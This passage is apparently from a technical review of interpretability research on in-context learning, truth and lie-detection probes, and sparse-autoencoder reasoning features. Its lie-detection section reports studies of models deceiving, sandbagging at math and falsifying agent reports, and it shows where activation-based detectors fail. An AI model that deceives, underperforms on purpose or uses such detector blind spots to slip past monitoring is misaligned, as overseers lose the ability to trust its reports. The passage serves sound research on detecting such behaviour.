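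They also noticed that each layer in a forward pass can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas gradient descent changes a layer according to errors passed back from later ones. They designed a version of gradient descent that doesn't use errors from later layers. It raised the average score for outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and for attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. These scores are still low, and the researchers could not rule out that the improvement came from something trivial, such as larger updates.

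### Random labels

Gradient descent updates a model's weights using the difference between the model's prediction and the answer given in the example, so wrong answers should lead to wrong weights. Swapping the two y values in the worked case changes the weight after one step from 1.2 to 0.9.

Some months before the gradient-descent papers appeared, Min, Lyu and colleagues tested whether language models use the labels in their prompts at all (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022). They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive review might be labeled "negative". They tested six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, with two ways of scoring the answers.

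Random labels usually lowered the models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, the models usually scored much higher than with no examples, though GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere often lowered it by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the more direct scoring method. Min and colleagues concluded that the model can already do tasks such as recognizing a positive review, and that the examples mostly show it the kind of text, the possible answers and how to format them.

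This result weakened the idea that these models learned the task from the pairs in the prompt. It does not rule out gradient descent, because finetuning on randomly labeled reviews could also teach a model to answer only "positive" or "negative".

Later work narrowed the result. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomizing them. A model that relied on what it already knew would still answer correctly, while one that learned from the prompt would give the reversed answers and score below 50%. The accuracy of small models barely changed, but that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the reversed labels.

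GPT-3, the largest model in Min's experiments, fell only to the level of guessing when all the labels were reversed. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they differ mostly because the researchers had different models. Training mattered as well as size. The largest PaLM models followed reversed labels, with accuracy as low as 31%, but versions that Google had further trained to follow instructions did not fall below guessing. These versions were better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so they could learn from the pairs but tended not to when the labels had a familiar meaning.

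Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that reversed labels usually made performance significantly worse across the models they tested. Models therefore don't always ignore the labels. This removes an objection to the idea that models learn from the prompt by gradient descent, but it doesn't support that idea, because a model could follow labels in many ways.

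### The question in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept extending the mathematics of transformers that can run gradient descent, or that learn to when trained on suitable problems. But the claim that ordinary language models finetune themselves as they read a prompt has not regained the support it lost in 2023, and experiments on language models have focused more on a different kind of mechanism.

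Those experiments look at attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that much of in-context learning comes from induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". Von Oswald and colleagues thought this mechanism could be a special case of gradient descent. In their two-layer models, the first layer learned to copy each answer next to its question, and the second performed the gradient step.

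Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activations encode which task the examples show. Steering with such an activation can make a model perform the task without any examples. To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced each head's activation with its average from intact prompts, and checked which replacements restored the right answer.

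Yin and Steinhardt disabled either induction heads or function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy on new tasks much more. Induction heads had seemed important partly because the two kinds overlap in behavior. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as disabling random ones.

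The earlier work also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads did matter for that in medium-sized and larger models. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads early in training, so induction may be a stage in their development.

This doesn't rule out gradient descent, since a gradient step also compresses examples into a single change. But the experiment identifies parts of real language models that in-context learning depends on, which the similarity scores did not.

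On the theoretical side, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in its weights, even with softmax attention. Suppose attention passes on the number 2 without the examples and 3 with them, and the next weight is 4. The result with the examples is 12. The block would also give 12 without them if the weight were 6. In general, if a is the attention output without the examples, a′ the output with them, and W the matrix of weights, the smallest change that works is

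ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model, as long as a isn't zero. It also allows any sensitivity to order, because changing the order changes a′ and therefore ΔW. Neither the order test nor the untrained-model comparison could refute it, but for the same reason we can't use it to determine which algorithm a model has learned.

Dherin and colleagues state that the model never computes this change. They also show that the weight changes from adding examples one by one have the form of gradient descent, but note that any series of additions can be written in that form with a suitable loss. Unlike finetuning's change to the weights, ΔW depends on the new question as well as the examples, so in general no single set of new weights would work for every question. Their evidence that the changes amount to useful learning comes from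 transformers trained on linear regression, where the changes closely resembled those made by finetuning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the prompt and to later blocks, and also tested it on regression.

Work in 2026 extended the theory to more algorithms and problems. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers classification with softmax attention, which von Oswald and colleagues had not analyzed. Kaneko and Baldwin's *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that when a prompt contains a model's earlier attempts and their scores, attention can imitate a reinforcement-learning update that favors the attempts that scored well. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

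*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a setting closer to that of a language model. In the regression experiments, the model had to infer nearly everything from the prompt, whereas here it stores some patterns in its weights during training and uses the prompt only to infer how much each earlier token should count. This also fits Min's results better, because a model that has already learned what a positive review looks like has much less to learn from the labels.

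## Probes for truth: negated sentences and irrelevant words

Language models sometimes write false statements about things they get right in other contexts. They may be repeating a common misconception or following an instruction to lie. If a model's activations held a readable signal of whether a statement is true, people could check that signal instead of trusting the text. Two groups reported finding such a signal in 2022 and 2023. This is a mechanistic claim about a concept the model represents, rather than about a drive or an algorithm.

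### Two ways to look for the signal

The first way uses statements that people have labeled. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They ran each statement through a language model and trained a small neural network to predict the label from the activations. To make sure this probe wasn't just learning facts about one topic, they always tested it on a topic they had left out of training.

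The probe averaged 71% accuracy on one model and 83% on another. When the researchers showed the first model a few labeled examples and asked it directly, it got only 54% right.

Labels are a problem if the goal is to learn what a model knows and people don't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which needs none. It works like this:

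1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

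Training minimizes the average of this loss over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes a pair unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. The confidence loss isn't enough alone either, because a probe could minimize it by assigning 0 to every statement.

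| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and says "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave higher test accuracy. CCS's accuracy therefore can't fall below 50%.

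Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also ran their own input-level control by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed at about 83%. They argued that CCS works because few features of a language model besides truth are likely to be consistent in this way.

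### Inserting "not"

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value but barely changes its words. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negation to test both methods. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on the larger LLaMA 30b, trained them on mostly non-negated statements, and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

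| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so on negated facts the probes were wrong more often than right. Results for statements about companies were similar, with 72 to 77% accuracy on the originals and 43 to 56% on the negations.

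One possible confound is whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "not". A probe that detected only this would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, which is 100% minus its score on the originals. The probes actually scored around 40%, which suggests that "not" affected them somewhat, but far less than it should have.

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original versions of the test facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still did little better than guessing. The researchers accepted that more negations would probably have helped, but they expected other confounds to remain. People can only label statements whose truth they know, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth.

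CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann gave it pairs of a fact and its negation. It reached a very low loss, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had mostly learned to detect "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss.

Subtracting the averages should have prevented this. The probes in these results had a hidden layer, so they could use differences that remained after the subtraction, but Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with other designs. Their pairs were much simpler than the movie reviews and other long prompts that Burns and colleagues had mostly used. The result shows that a probe can have low loss without tracking truth, but it doesn't show that CCS had failed on the original datasets.

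### Adding an irrelevant word

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, reused one of the original datasets, in which the question is whether a movie review is positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both versions of a question.

They first proved that CCS has no reason to prefer the review to the word. Let h be any yes/no property of a question. Here, h = 1 if the added word is "Shed" and h = 0 if it is "Banana". Now consider a probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h:

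| Added word | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed (h = 1) | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| Banana (h = 0) | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |

The probe achieves the minimum loss of zero, and its answer depends only on the added word. The same argument works for any property, such as whether the review has an even number of letters. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected confidence loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss.

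Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or even that the probe can be linear. The probe has to give a high probability to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana", and a low probability to the other two combinations. It can't do this by detecting "Shed" alone, because the word is in both versions of the question. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's activations make this possible.

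The researchers trained CCS on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, 50 times from different random starting points. On the ordinary prompts, CCS predicted the sentiment of the reviews well. With the added words, its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while many of the 50 probes identified the added word 100% of the time.

Adding an opinion to the prompt had the same effect. The researchers introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews whom everyone agrees with, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly.

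In another version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company, but it didn't include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they did well on other topics.

The added words had less effect on another model, a version of T5 that Google had further trained to follow instructions. The prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before it had a clear effect. Farquhar and colleagues also noted that the probe might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, so the results don't show that CCS found a representation of her beliefs.

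The experiments refuted the claim that consistency picks out what a model knows, but they did not show that the information was missing. A probe trained with labels still worked well on the altered prompts, although the researchers measured its accuracy on its own training data, which can inflate the result. In plots of the activations, the reviews still separated by sentiment, though less clearly than by the added word.

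So CCS seems to have found whatever varied most between the prompts. To support this, Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most and ignores consistency. PCA also picked up the added words, and on ordinary prompts its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than expected by chance. The consistency loss apparently had very little effect on the result. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method by changing the normalization step. Subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the next most prominent may not be knowledge either.

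### Training on both kinds of sentence

An obvious response to the negation result is to train the probe on negated sentences too. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this with simple statements about cities, and likewise combined "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers. When the training data include both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", whether the two names belong together no longer predicts the label.

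Training on statements and their opposites improved accuracy on other kinds of statements. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. Even CCS probes were this accurate, so CCS can find something close to truth when the training pairs are well chosen.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of such sentences, so the truth probes must have detected more than likelihood.

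To test whether the model used the direction, they then steered it from "false" toward "true" while it judged a false translation. The effect in the 13-billion-weight model was 0.85, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direction made from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. That direction may have scored so high because likelihood and truth are very closely correlated in the Spanish dataset.

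Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of why the earlier probes had failed. They found two directions that carry information about truth. One, G, has the same meaning in every sentence. The other, P, reverses in sentences with "not". Roughly,

activation ≈ average + tG + tsP

where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for plain sentences and −1 for negated ones. True and false plain sentences therefore differ along G + P, and negated ones along G − P. A simple probe trained on plain sentences uses G + P. How well this separates negated sentences depends on

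(G + P) · (G − P) = ‖G‖² − ‖P‖²

On negated sentences, the probe still works if G is longer than P and performs at chance if they are equally long. If P is longer, it labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier that separates the two directions. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. In role-play scenarios where the model either lied or told the truth, the classifier was right in 95% of cases, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for CCS.

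Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, later measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. Probes trained on plain sentences in these early layers classified negated ones almost perfectly backward. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, P and G accounted for about equal shares. By the middle layers G dominated, and probes trained only on plain sentences also worked on negated ones.

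The two-dimensional picture therefore probably describes one stage of the model's processing, and the choice of layer matters a lot. Layer choice doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they used the last few layers of an older model, where G should have been dominant.

### How far probes generalize in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now doubt that activations contain information related to truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. True statements tend to appear near other true statements in training text, so separating true from false helps a model predict what comes next. Researchers now disagree about how many situations a single probe can cover, and whether it can detect lies that a model tells on its own.

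The probes work best on facts that a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues found that the probes generalized much worse to statements that take several steps to check, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" or a claim about how many of five cities are in Germany. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports good transfer between most types of truth, including definitions, logic and fiction, but not to sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on all the types together restored strong performance, so a general direction exists, but a probe trained on one kind of truth may not find it.

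The most thorough recent controls are in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote. The researchers had models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. A probe can tell these answers apart just by detecting the character's system prompt, so they put the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

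In another of their tests, the true answers disobey an instruction. For example, the model is asked to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is incorrect but follows the instruction. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false answer scores above every true one. All results are for Llama 3.3 70B.

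| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | True answers disobey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with honest and deceptive characters | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

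The first row shows a version of the probes that had dealt with the negation problem. It generalizes to the characters, but in the last test it tracks obedience almost completely instead of truth. Every earlier probe except one did worse than chance on that test, and the exception was unreliable on other tests.

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score is unsurprising because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, but its 0.98 with the character prompts is good evidence that the change helped. They expect the probe to have other confounds. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for specific confounds but scored only 0.17 with the character prompts, so something they hadn't identified was affecting its score.

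These tests count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a character. Someone who thinks a model isn't lying when it plays a character could dispute some of the failures, but could hardly dispute the one with the brackets.

Lies are harder to detect when no prompt asks for them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.98, but all except 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in its test came from models instructed to deceive. On those 122 spontaneous replies, the detector could barely tell deception from truth. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Detectors had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but those based on activations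 did much worse on the models trained to lie. Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Probes did better in *Telling FIBS* (2026), where those trained on falsehoods about information in the prompt also detected politically motivated falsehoods, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. But their AUROC was only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at math. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can deceive with misleading statements that aren't false, which even a perfect truth probe would miss.

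A probe can also have a high score and still miss many lies. The probe for falsified reports in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate.

That probe read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, through which the researchers had replayed transcripts of a different model, Gemini, deceiving. The signal must therefore have come from the text, which is fine for monitoring but is not evidence of a state inside Gemini. This also fits *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which reports that earlier detectors often failed on new types of lies, particularly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that on one such dataset, built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only one of three standard probes detected the lies, and it had been trained on the benchmark itself.

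## Reasoning features in sparse autoencoders: adding a few words to ordinary text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labeled examples, so researchers can decide what to look for after training it, rather than beforehand as with a truth probe. Since 2025, several groups have concluded that some SAE features represent reasoning, mainly because these features are more active when a model solves a problem step by step than when it processes other text, and because steering with them makes the model reason for longer.

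Much of this work is on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long step-by-step reasoning before they answer. The models often backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another, and their reasoning is full of words like "wait", "but" and "alternatively". A feature that fires (has high activation) on such passages could represent reconsidering, or it could just detect the word "wait".

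### The evidence for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) present one of the most detailed cases in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, first released in 2025. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. To find candidate reasoning features, they compared the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, and picked ten words that were much more common in the reasoning. They then gave each feature a ReasonScore, which is high if the feature is active mainly around those words and responds to many of them instead of one or two.

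The researchers read examples for the 200 top-scoring features and judged that 46 of the features tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with the most promising ones. The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and one set of science questions (GPQA Diamond), based on the majority answer from four attempts.

| Feature used for steering | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
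|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% |

Feature 16778 lengthened the reasoning on MATH-500 by about 20%, while feature 3942 shortened it. The rise in accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7% is only four more correct answers, since the test has 30 problems. Galichin and colleagues tried all 46 features on MATH-500 and kept the nine that did best, so some of the improvement there is probably luck.

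The researchers had other evidence that is harder to explain away. When they fitted SAEs to the base model from which the reasoning model was made, none of the 46 features appeared. Only 4% appeared when the base model read reasoning text, compared with 51 to 60% when the reasoning model read reasoning text. A feature that only detected the word "wait" should have appeared in the base model too, since it was reading the same words. But the researchers counted a feature as present only if its direction had stayed nearly the same, so they acknowledged that they could have missed features whose direction had shifted during finetuning.

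Other groups made similar claims using different methods:

- Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, increased or reduced backtracking and expressions of uncertainty in several DeepSeek models. They steered with differences between average activations, not SAE features.
- Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied features from runs with step-by-step reasoning into runs without it.
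- *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selected features that raise the probability of keywords for a reasoning strategy, and reports that steering with them raised accuracy by 7 percentage points by redirecting models from wrong paths.

In January 2026, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* listed it as a finding that interpretable, steerable directions represent reasoning behaviors.

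### Inserting a feature's strongest tokens

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether a few words were enough to make such features fire. Their procedure was:

1. Take 1,000 pieces of reasoning and 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, mostly from the web, each up to 64 tokens long. For every feature, record its highest activation anywhere in each piece.
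2. Rank the features by how much higher they are on reasoning, and keep the top 100 as candidates.
3. For each candidate, find the tokens in the reasoning text on which its average activation is highest.
4. Insert three of these tokens into ordinary texts, at the front, scattered about, or in place of other words. Some versions insert two pairs of neighboring tokens or one run of three instead.
5. Measure how much the feature's activation has risen compared with the unaltered texts.

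If the tokens that activate a feature most strongly were "wait", "but" and "let", adding them to a restaurant review might make it begin "Wait But Let the soup was cold". The review contains no more reasoning than before, so if the feature represents reasoning, its activation should hardly change.

For both the ranking and the final measurement, Ma and colleagues used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

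d = (average in group 1 − average in group 2) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 6 on altered texts and 4 on the originals, with a standard deviation of 2.5, then d = 0.8. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens and sorted each feature into one of four classes by its largest effect. The last column gives the average over their 14 main configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts.

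| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Average share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45 to 90% of the candidates fell into the first three classes across 22 configurations, but that range fits only the 14 main ones. Including the extra models and ranking methods in their appendix widens it to 43 to 96%.

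The headline figure counts some very small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean a random altered text had a higher activation than a random original only about 56% of the time; at a d of 0.8, it would be about 71%. Without the weak class, the range for the main configurations falls to 29–75%. The difference is largest for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. On one set of reasoning texts, 43 of its 100 candidates counted as token-sensitive, but 35 of those were weak and only one was strongly token-driven.

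Even so, the effects were large for many features. In one layer of Gemma-3-4B, 66 of the 100 candidate features were strongly token-driven. In the configuration where Ma and colleagues compared all eight methods of adding tokens, simply putting them at the front was usually the most effective.

A simpler check in the same paper also counts against a general reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues ranked features separately on two sets of reasoning texts, one of hard math problems and the other of questions from many fields. In the six Gemma-3 layers they compared, the two rankings shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. Math may well need different kinds of reasoning from other questions, but the two sets also differ in style and vocabulary, which could also explain the low overlap.

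### Counterexamples written by a language model

About a quarter of the candidate features in the main configurations showed no clear response to the inserted tokens. These features might represent reasoning, or they might detect a pattern too long or too loose for three tokens to reproduce. Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for such patterns.

Gemini received a feature's strongest tokens and some texts that made it fire, and proposed what the feature was detecting. It then wrote ordinary texts that had the same pattern but were meant to contain no reasoning. It also reworded the reasoning texts without changing their meaning. An ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature above half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A reworded text counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to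 find three of each.

Gemini did not classify any of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations, or any of the 117 from the three extra models, as a genuine reasoning feature.

Many of these features responded to stock phrases. One fired on the "I" in "First, I need to", including in "First, I need to remove the core of the apple." Another fired on reasoning about how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It also fired on a story about someone who "comprehensively filtered the water supply", but not on a paraphrase of the sticker problem that still explained the subtraction.

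Other counterexamples are less convincing. For one feature, a supposedly non-reasoning text describes a person checking their car who says, "I need to figure out which tire looks low." That sounds like reasoning about a practical problem, and a feature for planning ought to fire on it. Some paraphrases removed the reasoning along with the wording. In one case, the original was a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI, and the paraphrase only stated that the risks are greatest during data collection.

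The standard is also very strict, because three failures of each kind are enough to reject a feature, however often it gets other texts right. Gemini both searched for those failures and made the final classification. As a positive control, researchers could run the same search on features whose meaning is not in dispute, such as one for French text, and see how many survive. If Gemini could break those as easily, its rejection of every reasoning feature would mean little.

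### Steering with random features

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with each of its top three candidate features. Without steering, the model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA. With steering, it scored 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% on AIME, and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% on GPQA. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The steering may have disrupted the model's answers, which would tell us little about what the features represent.

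They put little weight on this experiment themselves. Steering a feature that only detects the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and this alone can lead it to check its work and get more answers right. Better accuracy after steering is therefore compatible with the feature tracking either reasoning or just the word.

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) added the missing comparison with randomly chosen features, using the same model as Galichin and colleagues. Steering with random features raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.6 percentage points. The best group of features raised it by 4.6, about as much as a feature chosen by ReasonScore. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the choice of feature.

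Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that even adding random noise to the same model's activations made it write "Wait" more often, and its output remained coherent. Their backtracking vector had a much larger effect than the noise, so the choice of direction does affect how often a model backtracks.

### Why sparsity favors a fixed cue

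Ma and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick out words like "wait". An SAE has to reproduce the model's activations using few features. One common way to enforce this is to add a penalty equal to the total size of the feature activations multiplied by a constant, λ. This penalizes the SAE for representing anything spread thinly over many directions.

In their simplified model, the activation on a piece of reasoning is

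h = av + bg

Here v is the direction for a fixed cue, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The content of the reasoning, g, varies from text to text and is spread evenly over n other directions, with overall strength b. The SAE has one feature for each direction, and all the directions are at right angles to each other, so any loss must come from the penalty.

This lets us work out each feature separately. If the activation along one direction is x, the SAE chooses the value z that minimizes

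(x − z)² + λ|z|

The solution is to move x toward zero by λ/2, or to set it to zero if it is already within λ/2 of zero. Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its energy (its squared size). The content starts with the same total energy as the cue on average, but its typical size along any one of the n directions is 1/√n. With 100 directions that is 0.1, which equals the cutoff. With 900 it is 0.033, so the SAE sets nearly all of the content to zero.

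The theorem puts an upper limit on the share of the content's energy that survives:

share ≤ √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2b

| Directions for the content (n) | u | Upper limit on the share | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The exact values, from a formula in the proof, show an even greater loss than the limit suggests. Ma and colleagues proved a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features instead of using a penalty.

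All of this assumes that reasoning is spread evenly over hundreds of directions. If a model represented backtracking along a single direction, regardless of the words it used, then by the same calculation an SAE would preserve that direction as well as it preserves the cue. The theorem also leaves out how SAEs learn their features. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which seems right. It explains how an SAE could miss reasoning, but we still need experiments to find out whether it does.

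### Could a real reasoning feature pass?

The insertion test is somewhat biased against the features. Ma and colleagues chose tokens that had already activated a feature, so the same tokens are likely to activate it elsewhere, whatever it represents. They also recorded only the highest activation in each text, so one strong response was enough to give a text a high score. And a real backtracking feature might respond to "wait", because that word usually signals a change of plan in a model's own reasoning.

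Ma and colleagues don't report two comparisons that would show how much this matters. The first would insert random tokens, or the strongest tokens of some other feature, to check that the effect doesn't come from disrupting the text. The second would run the whole test on features unrelated to reasoning. If three tokens also activated most of those, the result would reflect something about SAEs in general but little about reasoning features in particular.

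A feature may also respond to both the cue and the content, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Separating the possibilities takes four kinds of text:

| Text | Word detector | Pure reasoning feature | Feature for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with cue words | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Reasoning without cue words | Silent | Fires | Fires, perhaps less |
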